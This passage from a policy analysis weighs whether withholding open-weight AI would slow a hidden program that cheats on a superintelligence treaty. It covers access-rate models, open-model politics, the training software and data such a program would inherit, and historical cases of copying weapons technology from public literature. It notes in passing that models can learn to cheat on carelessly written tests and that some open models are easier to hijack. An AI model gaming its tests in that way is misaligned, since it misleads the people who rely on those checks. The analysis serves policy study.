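Commey also models the argument mathematically. A laboratory has built an AI that people could use for attack or defence, and must decide whether to release it. If it doesn't, everyone else must wait for an *adequate substitute*, meaning any other system that does the same job well enough. Each group obtains one at a random time, at a rate of λ (lambda) per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance of obtaining one in the next month is the same however long the group has already waited.

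Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is therefore 1.05 years for these adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. He chose the rates for illustration and did not measure them.

Withholding gives the adversaries an advantage in access exactly when their rate is higher than the defenders'. To show this, Commey adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability, counting later years for less:

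expected access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Here ρ (rho) is the discount rate, which he sets at 0.35 a year. The total is 2.09 discounted years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders, so the advantage is only about two months. That advantage is an average, and defenders would still get a substitute first about 42 per cent of the time.

A release gives the capability to everyone immediately, so by any later date it has helped only those who would otherwise still be waiting:

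gain from release after t years = usefulness × e^(−λt)

If the AI is equally useful to everyone, the gains after two years are:

| Group | Rate (a year) | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 85% | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 75% | 0.25 |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | about 0% | about 1.00 |

Defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries, as the argument against withholding predicts. But opportunistic attackers, such as petty criminals who can download a model but could never steal one, gain the most. With Commey's baseline figures for usefulness instead of equal ones, defenders still gain more (0.23) than sophisticated adversaries (0.16).

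The gain from a release also depends on the date. After six months, a release would have added 0.62 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, because most of both groups would otherwise still be waiting. Withholding therefore slows a capable state at first, and critics have a stronger case when they argue that the effect does not last.

### Closing one route of several

A group may have several routes to a substitute. If the routes are independent, their rates add together, because the group needs only one to succeed.

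In an invented example, a hidden program might succeed through its own work at a rate of 0.20 a year, through espionage at 0.30 and through other people's open releases at 0.45. The total is 0.95, the same as Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries, and the average wait is 1.05 years. If the parties to a treaty closed the open-release route completely, the total would fall to 0.50 and the average wait would rise to 2.0 years, a gain of a little over eleven months for the parties.

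Suppose also, again with invented figures, that a university's security team has a total rate of 0.70, of which 0.60 comes from open releases and 0.10 from its own work. Closing the open route would lengthen its average wait from 1.43 years to ten. The same policy would delay the state by less than a year and the university by more than eight, unless somebody gave the university access in another way.

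The gain against the hidden program depends on how good its other routes are. The table keeps open releases at 0.45 a year and varies the rest:

| Own work and espionage together (a year) | Average wait with open releases | Average wait without them | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.5 years | 5.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.50 | 1.05 years | 2.0 years | 11 months |
| 1.00 | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
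| 2.00 | 5 months | 6 months | 1 month |

Withholding would delay a hidden program with few chips and no useful spies by years, which puts it at the top of the table. A state with excellent spies belongs near the bottom, because withholding would delay it very little. The argument against withholding therefore requires that other routes be fast as well as available, and secrecy probably slows at least the program's own work.

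### Where the model fits a treaty badly

Commey models a single laboratory deciding what to do with its own AI, rather than a treaty. Releases by foreign competitors are among the routes that remain open in his model. If all the major developers withheld together, that route would narrow as well. A laboratory may be right that its own restraint is pointless because a rival will publish anyway, but this is a weak objection to an agreement that also binds the rival.

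The laboratory has also already built the AI, whereas a treaty against superintelligence is meant to stop anyone from building one. If nobody has built one, a hidden program has no finished system to steal or download. Spying and open releases could still bring the program closer to superintelligence, but it would have to do the remaining work itself.

The routes would probably not be independent either. A state that lost its free supply might spend more on spies. Commey lets each group choose how much effort to make, and his equations imply that a group tries harder when the rate it gets without effort falls. If the invented program responded by raising the combined rate of its own work and espionage from 0.50 to 0.60, closing the open route would delay it by about seven months instead of eleven. But closing the open route might also slow the program's own work, because its researchers learn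 from public papers. If the rate for its own work fell from 0.20 to 0.10 and espionage stayed the same, the average wait would be 2.5 years and the delay about seventeen months.

In the model, a group also either has an adequate substitute or gets no benefit, and Commey says that partial substitutes would need a more complicated model. But hidden programs would probably progress in stages. They might use an open-weight model to write code and a stolen method to train the next model, and both would help long before the program had everything it needed.

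### Commey's results do not favour release in general

Commey explicitly denies that a faster adversary makes release the better policy. He compares four policies:

- keeping the AI behind a controlled service;
- giving it to selected defenders and publishing it later;
- publishing the weights at once with safeguards;
- publishing them at once with few restrictions.

He scores each by its benefits minus its harms. Open releases also carry a one-time cost, because nobody can recall the copies.

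With Commey's baseline figures, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI 1.72 years before everyone else. It scores −1.067, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and release with few restrictions −1.955. Commey warns against taking the 1.72 years as advice, partly because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

An early start helps only if the selected defenders put protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute. At the baseline rates, they have about a 72 per cent chance of doing so. Commey finds that a one-year start would succeed only 11 per cent of the time if the defenders were much slower and the adversary much faster.

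He also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and release with few restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These figures depend heavily on which combinations he included, so they are not odds. Controlled access came out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions, and in 32.3 per cent with a wider one.

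In one of his counterexamples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, so after one year a release has given the adversaries 3.7 times as much as the defenders. The invented program would also have a rate of 0.2 if it had to rely on its own work. A treaty that isolated a cheat could therefore create the conditions in which publishing helps the cheat most.

Commey agrees with the critics that withholding another AI does not take the capability away from an adversary that already has a substitute. Withholding it could still be worthwhile if that prevented enough misuse by other people to make up for what defenders lost.

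### When publishing helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked an earlier version of the same question, and Commey builds on their answer. They say that how much a publication helps an attacker depends on whether the attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway and can use it. The attackers who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. An amateur may be unable to follow a paper on training methods, while a leading laboratory may already have had the idea.

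Whether a rich state falls in this zone depends on what people publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think that code mostly helps less skilled users, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. New scientific ideas help skilled people who could not quite have come up with them alone. Weights help those who cannot afford to train the model. A hidden program may have plenty of money but is short of the chips needed for training, so weights could be valuable even to a state with first-rate scientists.

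The release of GPT-2, an early language model, shows why withholding only part of the work may fail. In 2019, OpenAI announced the model but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show how easily a malicious group could do the same. They knew what to build because OpenAI had described it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many people may be able to recreate a model from a paper even when very few could have had the original idea. This favours withholding ideas early and suggests that withholding weights after publishing the method achieves less.

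Publication can also help defenders, and how much depends on whether a defence exists. When somebody reveals a software flaw, the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. By contrast, if scientists had published their work on enriching uranium in the 1960s, it would have helped India and Pakistan build bombs, but a centrifuge design would not have helped either country build better shelters. A method for training a dangerous AI with fewer chips might be closer to the nuclear case, since knowing the method would not obviously help anyone stop an AI that a hidden program had built with it.

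They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They do not consider other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and public oversight, so this is not a case for secrecy overall.

They also reject two common arguments against restraint. The first is that a powerful state would manage without the published work. They reply that one should consider all the possible wrongdoers, many of whom have less talent and computing power. This reply is good in a debate about fraud or propaganda, but weaker for a treaty aimed mainly at states that cheat. The second argument is that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They reply that researchers should ask which rule they want the whole field to follow, and a treaty could put such a rule into effect.

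### Who wants open weights, and why

Most of the political support for open weights has little to do with treaties. In July 2026, a group of companies signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urges the American government not to restrict open models prematurely. Microsoft counts more than 270 signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need comparable models because attackers already use advanced AI, and that outside researchers can find faults in a model they can examine. They also warn that depending on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

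The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* points out that training an advanced model can cost billions of dollars, which is more than most universities, startups and governments can pay. Two days before the industry letter, more than 200 startups told the government in a letter that restrictions could give the largest AI companies a monopoly.

Access to a company's models can end suddenly. According to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in early June to stop non-Americans from using its two most powerful models. Anthropic found screening its users too complicated, so it withdrew the models for everyone. This added to interest in open models, especially Chinese ones, which were already gaining users because they were cheaper.

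Many of the letter's supporters have a commercial interest in open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their services, and that many signatories want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic. It also relays a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. A company's signature is therefore poor evidence that it has weighed the risks, though this doesn't make the argument about defenders wrong.

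Some defenders also cannot run downloadable models. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 and recommends running on at least 64 AI chips. A small hospital is unlikely to have that many, whereas a hidden site with 75,000 H100e could run hundreds of copies. A release like this may help the state within days but the hospital only after somebody makes a smaller version. In Commey's model, such delays strengthen the case for giving selected defenders an early start.

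The US government has mostly supported American open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the government's voluntary review of advanced AI would exclude open models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, specified in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the exemption was for American models and that developers might later have to submit for review any that made a breakthrough in capability.

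Officials are warier of Chinese models. By autumn 2026 they were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not imposed restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a way to increase the supply of American open-weight models. Companies would release them on a regular schedule after independent risk tests, and in return would get protection from competition law when they cooperate on security.

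China's leaders also want both openness and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for more open source and for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* examines a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had talked with Chinese companies about limits on the most advanced models, though it was unclear whether any would take effect.

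Neither the American nor the Chinese government can control the supply of open-weight models alone. American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but Commey points out that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China cannot recall copies held abroad. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

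## What software, data and models a hidden program inherits

On its first day, the hidden site with 75,000 H100e would have free software for nearly every stage of building a language model, trillions of words of text to train on, and several finished models only months behind the best. It would mainly lack the material and experience that companies use to turn these into a better model.

### Software, text and technical reports

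PyTorch, a library that Meta started and a nonprofit foundation now runs, handles the arithmetic of training. A researcher describes a network in a few hundred lines of code, and PyTorch calculates how to adjust every parameter after each batch of training text. Without such a library, a hidden program's staff would have to work out those calculations for every new design and write fast versions for each type of chip.

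Large models do not fit on one chip, so developers have to divide them. Nvidia's Megatron-LM can split a single layer across neighbouring chips, put different layers on different machines, and give each group of machines its own share of the training text. Microsoft's DeepSpeed does related work and reduces the memory each chip needs. Specialist teams spent years learning how to make thousands of chips exchange results without leaving most of them idle, and a hidden program can use much of that work without having to repeat it.

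Other free software runs trained models. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, fits many requests into a chip's memory so that the chip can answer them together. This also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program marks the attempts, and the training software makes successful answers more likely. Generating the attempts usually takes much of the computing time. verl, a library from TikTok's owner ByteDance, connects the software that generates the attempts with the software that updates the model.

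The usual starting point for text is Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Raw pages are full of menus, advertisements and duplicates, so Hugging Face cleaned them up to make FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. DeepSeek trained V3 on a similar amount, 14.8 trillion tokens, but it added more mathematics and code and has not published the dataset.

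This cleaning saves more work than it used to, because developers now train on much more text. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research on the subject, the amount of data per active parameter has grown about threefold a year since 2022 in open-weight language models. (A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for any one token.)

A hidden program can use technical reports to avoid repeating other developers' experiments. DeepSeek's report on V3 gives the number of layers, the size of each training step and a way to train with less precise numbers, which can roughly double the speed of the arithmetic. A team that starts from these settings can skip many of the small runs DeepSeek needed to choose them, although published results are often hard to reproduce.

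### Open weights, open data and an open recipe

A model has open data if its training text is public, and an open recipe if others have the instructions and code to repeat the training. Few developers offer both. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, does for its Olmo models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and describes its method but keeps its training text private.

| | Olmo 3 (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
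|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Public | Public |
| Description of the method | Public | Public |
| Training text | Public | Private |
| Code for preparing the text | Public | Private |
| Training code | Public | Some components public |
| Copies saved during training | Public | Private |

Like DeepSeek, most Chinese open-weight developers do not release their training data, data preparation methods or training code, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out.

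Olmo is much more useful than DeepSeek-V3 for learning to train models. If an attempt to reproduce Olmo goes wrong halfway through, an engineer can compare it with the copy of the model that Ai2 saved at the same point. With V3, the engineer has only the finished model and cannot tell whether a fault comes from the training text, the code or the settings. But the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion, so a hidden program could learn most from Olmo but get better results by building on a stronger model.

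### What a training cost leaves out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this figure excludes its earlier research and its tests of designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of building a cluster. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3's base model into R1, its reasoning model, at $294,000, excluding the cost of training the base model.

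The hidden site could supply 2.788 million chip-hours in about a day and a half. The table extends this calculation to other models, using the computation that Epoch AI estimates for each named model except V3, and assumes that the whole site runs as efficiently as DeepSeek's much smaller cluster:

| Model | Weights | Training computation | Time at the hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Public | 3 × 10^24 | 1.5 days |
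| Kimi K2.5 | Public | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3 days |
| Largest Chinese models | Mixed | about 2 × 10^25 | 10 days |
| GPT-5 | Private | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 1 month |
| Grok 4 | Private | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 8.5 months |

The figure for the largest Chinese models comes from ChinaTalk, which also draws on Epoch AI. A site this large would save only days of chip time by downloading a model instead of repeating its final training run. It would save much more on work the published figures leave out, because the weights already benefit from the developer's private data and discarded experiments.

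Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, shows how much that work can help. It scores 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many tests. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released six months earlier, scores 147.4 and may have used about 86 times as much computation. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, and the computation estimate for Grok is speculative, but chips alone can't explain such a large difference in computation. Moonshot had six more months of public research to read, and distillation may also have helped.

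### What companies keep to themselves

A developer has to choose how much web text, code and mathematics to train on, and in what order. Finding a good mixture takes many trial runs, and companies rarely publish their mixtures in full. They also keep most of their training environments private. A practice task in one of these environments might contain a broken program, a description of the fault and a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. If the task is carelessly written, a model can learn to cheat on the tests.

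Z.ai, another Chinese company, showed the value of post-training with its open-weight GLM models. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3, from August 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, from June, and that every gain came from post-training. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 therefore had the results of the same base training, but not the tasks and methods used to turn that base into GLM-5.3.

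Papers also seldom describe failed experiments, so a hidden program would repeat some unless its staff had the tacit knowledge to avoid them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives skill as the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results and traces the company's GLM models back to March 2021. A hidden program that copied the latest model in an afternoon would still lack the skill Z.ai developed over those five years of practice.

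Running a large cluster is hard to learn from papers too. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, which gives more detail on failures than most, lists 419 unexpected stops in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. If the chips at the hidden site failed at the same rate, a run across all 75,000 would stop about every forty minutes. Public software can save a run's progress and restart it, but engineers still have to work out which chip, cable or program caused the fault.

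Finally, a hidden program lacks data from users. A company with millions of customers can see which answers they reject and which suggested changes programmers keep.

### How disclosure has changed

American companies used to publish much more of their AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues judge in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies now disclose very little about how they develop AI, even when they release the weights. They recall that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training method and data in detail in 2020. In 2022, Google published measurements of how computing power, data and network design affect a model's performance.

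Fist and colleagues want companies to resume publishing this kind of general science. They think that most leading American and Chinese companies already understand it, so publication would mainly inform governments and outside researchers. If they are right, a hidden program that recruited from one of those companies would gain little from the publications. Fist and colleagues would still allow companies to withhold some recent breakthroughs, especially those that foreign rivals lack.

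In April 2026, Meta also withheld the weights of its strongest model at the time, Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API, a connection to the company's own servers. Muse Spark was a much stronger successor to Meta's Llama models, for years the best-known American open-weight family. Meta could still release the weights of other models.

Other American companies still release some weights. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google published Gemma 4 in April 2026. But the Manhattan Institute complains that developers cannot plan around such releases because they are voluntary one-offs. It also complains that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. In Europe, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence in December 2025. Swiss universities released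 Apertus the same year, with its training data and code as well as its weights.

A hidden program would therefore depend mostly on Chinese developers for strong open models. Webster notes that observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would make these developers close their models, but the developers kept releasing open ones. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed a more serious restriction, which would require companies to get a licence to export the weights and core private technology of the most advanced models.

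According to ChinaTalk, the draft covers a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's ten best on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

No released Chinese model is known to meet the first test, and only four meet the second, including Kimi K3. The third is vague enough to cover many more. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the draft slightly differently, tying the size test to models trained on data that China considers important to national security or the economy.

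The proposal would not end open releases by itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal exempts technology already in the public domain and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry took comments until 15 November. In ChinaTalk's view, the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

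Some companies became more cautious within weeks. In November, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had done the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A hidden program that downloaded Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to restore those abilities with its own training.

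An export rule would hinder a hidden program in China much less than one in another country, because a Chinese agency could ask Alibaba for the weights directly and no export would take place. To slow a program in China, a treaty would have to restrict what companies share with their own governments as well as what they publish.

### How far open models trail closed ones

To measure the gap, researchers usually find the earliest closed model that matched an open model's score and count the months between the two releases. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average gap of three months on its index. Later results vary with the test:

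| Measured by | Published | Abilities tested | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and it performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also asked models to break into a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

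The second result rests on fewer tests, and the simulated network had no active defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the institute probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to get the most out of them. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat. Epoch AI's October figure gives no sign that the gap kept narrowing, but it comes from different tests and a newer model.

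An open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. In June 2026, the blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 much weaker at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

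According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in joint tests by the two governments but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Open models may trail by even more than such results suggest, because companies can tune models for well-known public tests and can use new closed models internally before releasing them.

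The best open models can now do useful work for a hidden program. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that companies pay Anthropic for, whereas they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A model with these skills could plausibly also help a small staff write and repair training software.

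### Using it without help

Much of the public software works best on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, for example, wrote parts of V3's training code for the H800. A hidden site with Huawei chips, or a mixture of smuggled chips, would have to rewrite and test some of this software. Chinese companies increasingly publish versions for Chinese chips, which makes this easier.

Running a free model can also be expensive. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hidden program would use chip time rather than pay these advertised prices. Smaller models need less chip time, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

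Maintaining public software also takes work. When a public library changes, its users often have to update other software to match. A hidden program can download the fixes, but if it has modified its copy of the library, it has to make each fix work with its own changes without asking the maintainers for help.

Someone may also have tampered with the software. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as one of PyTorch's components. For five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch in the usual way could get the attacker's package instead, which sent files from their computers to the attacker. PyTorch's maintainers discovered the package and warned users, but a private copy inside a hidden site would not get the same public scrutiny.

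Weights are harder to inspect than software, because reading billions of numbers does not show how a model will behave. The Manhattan Institute notes that independent tests found Chinese open models much easier to hijack than American ones, and that several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. Training could produce such behaviour without deliberate sabotage, but a government that relied on a rival country's model would have to consider both possibilities and spend time testing it.

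### Military users

The Chinese military already uses or wants to use public models, according to McFaul and Bresnick, who have read thousands of its purchasing notices. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes notices from the past three years that ask for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies. One unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents and analyse flight paths. Others wanted it to control groups of unmanned vehicles, practise cyberattacks or support propaganda.

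In May 2025, a Chinese military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run two models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, for research on electromagnetic and infrared signals. DeepSeek-70B was probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. If so, the laboratory was planning to use an American open-weight model on American chips that the United States had forbidden it to buy.

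These notices show what military units asked for, not what they received or how well it worked. Many of them require domestic technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell how widely the military uses AI or American chips. The units also published their requests, which a hidden program would not do. There is some evidence of secret use by criminals. Ding and Anderson cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

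All of these users were applying finished models, which is much easier than building better ones. McFaul and Bresnick believe that China's leading companies, not its government, develop the country's most capable AI. If a treaty stopped those companies from building stronger models, a military laboratory that had only used their products would have little experience building its own.

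## What secret programs and isolated readers have got from open literature

The staff of a hidden AI program could read everything that is public but could not ask the authors questions. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory tested how far readers in that position could get towards designing an atomic bomb.

### A bomb designed from a library

From May 1964 to April 1967, the Livermore laboratory in California had a few young physicists try to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), they had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because nobody knew which country would be the next, or "Nth", to build a bomb. American physicists had kept fission research out of journals during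 the Second World War, but by 1964 a large literature was open to anyone.

According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the physicists could use open literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but had to avoid classified information. They and the committee monitoring them had to communicate only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer by looking surprised.

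The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but David Dobson and Robert Selden took three, with about three person-years of effort. They produced a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build, and a veteran weapons designer told them afterwards that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They could probably have finished sooner with the easier of two types of bomb, but they chose the harder one, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers pointed out that a government might care more about quick results.

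However, nobody built the weapon or made the plutonium for it. According to an appendix to the laboratory's report, the plutonium plant would cost $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive considers access to such material still the greatest barrier to building a bomb. The nearest equivalent for a hidden AI program is chips, which it cannot get from published methods either.

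The physicists were also unusually able. James Frank, who edited the report, said that not just any three physicists would have succeeded, because these were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They worked inside a weapons laboratory and recorded possible security leaks they came across there and in print. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew from the start that a bomb could work.

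Dobson and Selden had therefore reached a result that was already about twenty years old. They saw no way to design the more powerful thermonuclear bomb without test explosions. A hidden AI program would be better off in this respect, because its staff could test many ideas on their own chips without outsiders noticing.

### Iraq's attempt to build what it had read about

Iraq tried to use a published technology on an industrial scale. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, the government started a secret program to enrich uranium, that is, to raise the share of the rare form that can explode. One of the program's methods, electromagnetic separation, uses strong magnets to separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones.

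The United States used this method in the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb program, and abandoned it soon after the war. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* notes that the details had been public for decades. Davis and Kay, who were members of the inspection teams that went to Iraq in 1991, confirm in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the Iraqis started from unclassified Manhattan Project data. They then built several generations of prototypes and added modern computer controls. Foreign experts had overlooked the method because they thought it obsolete.

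Iraq did not have to invent the method, because it was in the literature, but it still had a great deal to do. The main plant, at Tarmiya, was designed for 70 large separators. When American aircraft bombed it in 1991, about nine years after the research began, 8 were running and 17 were being assembled. Iraq declared that the plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent, compared with a planned 15 to 30 kilograms a year at more than 90 per cent.

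Davis and Kay do not know whether Iraq could have got all 70 separators working as designed, but they were impressed by its engineers and thought the country was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Free documents were a small part of what the wider nuclear program used. It employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and it bought equipment from abroad, along with leaked designs for other methods.

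Some of the literature may even have held the program back. Albright and O'Neill (1999), in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, draw on interviews with Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist who had left Iraq. He said that much of what the Iraqis collected was unhelpful, false starts delayed them, and they struggled to tell which published figures to trust. They also avoided inviting outside experts on the most sensitive subjects, for fear of revealing the program. Albright and O'Neill found Hamza's own report deficient and his interviews inconsistent, so his account calls for some caution.

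Bad management was another cause of delay. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming each other. In 1985 they promised Saddam Hussein a breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be, and by 1987 they were clearly going to miss the deadline. The program improved after a reorganisation and after its new head ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. The delays therefore do not show how much was missing from the documents, since a better-run state might have got much further with the same reading.

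### What written instructions leave out

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, found a case in which success was easier to judge. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser, which was fairly cheap and small enough for several to fit in a room. In 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later the North American scientists who had helped them, and reported the results in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974).

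Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although much had been written and several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory that already had one, telephoned its staff or hired someone from it. Even then, they often failed at first and had to go back with more questions.

Collins gives an example of the difficulty in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A circuit diagram showed a wire between two parts of the laser but did not show that the wire had to be short. A builder working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor near the top. The scientists who built the originals might not have thought to mention this, because they didn't fully understand why their lasers worked.

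Some omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles contained enough to prove that it had built the laser but never enough to let others build one. Competition was part of the reason, and fuller articles would have helped readers. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

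Collins's result also does not prove that copying from print is impossible, and he does not claim it does. Two other laboratories had developed a more advanced version of the laser within six months of the Canadians. Still, missing know-how can delay even experts. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals, and *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes this partly to a lack of tacit knowledge.

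MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, apply the same idea to the bomb. They argue that if experienced designers died without training successors, people who wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, uses the Soviet Union as an example. A spy at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, had given the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first bomb, but they still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Much of that time was spent producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, but Soviet scientists also had to develop their own engineering skills.

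This is compatible with the success of the Nth Country Experiment, because its physicists never had to build anything. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take shortcuts could make a crude weapon fairly quickly.

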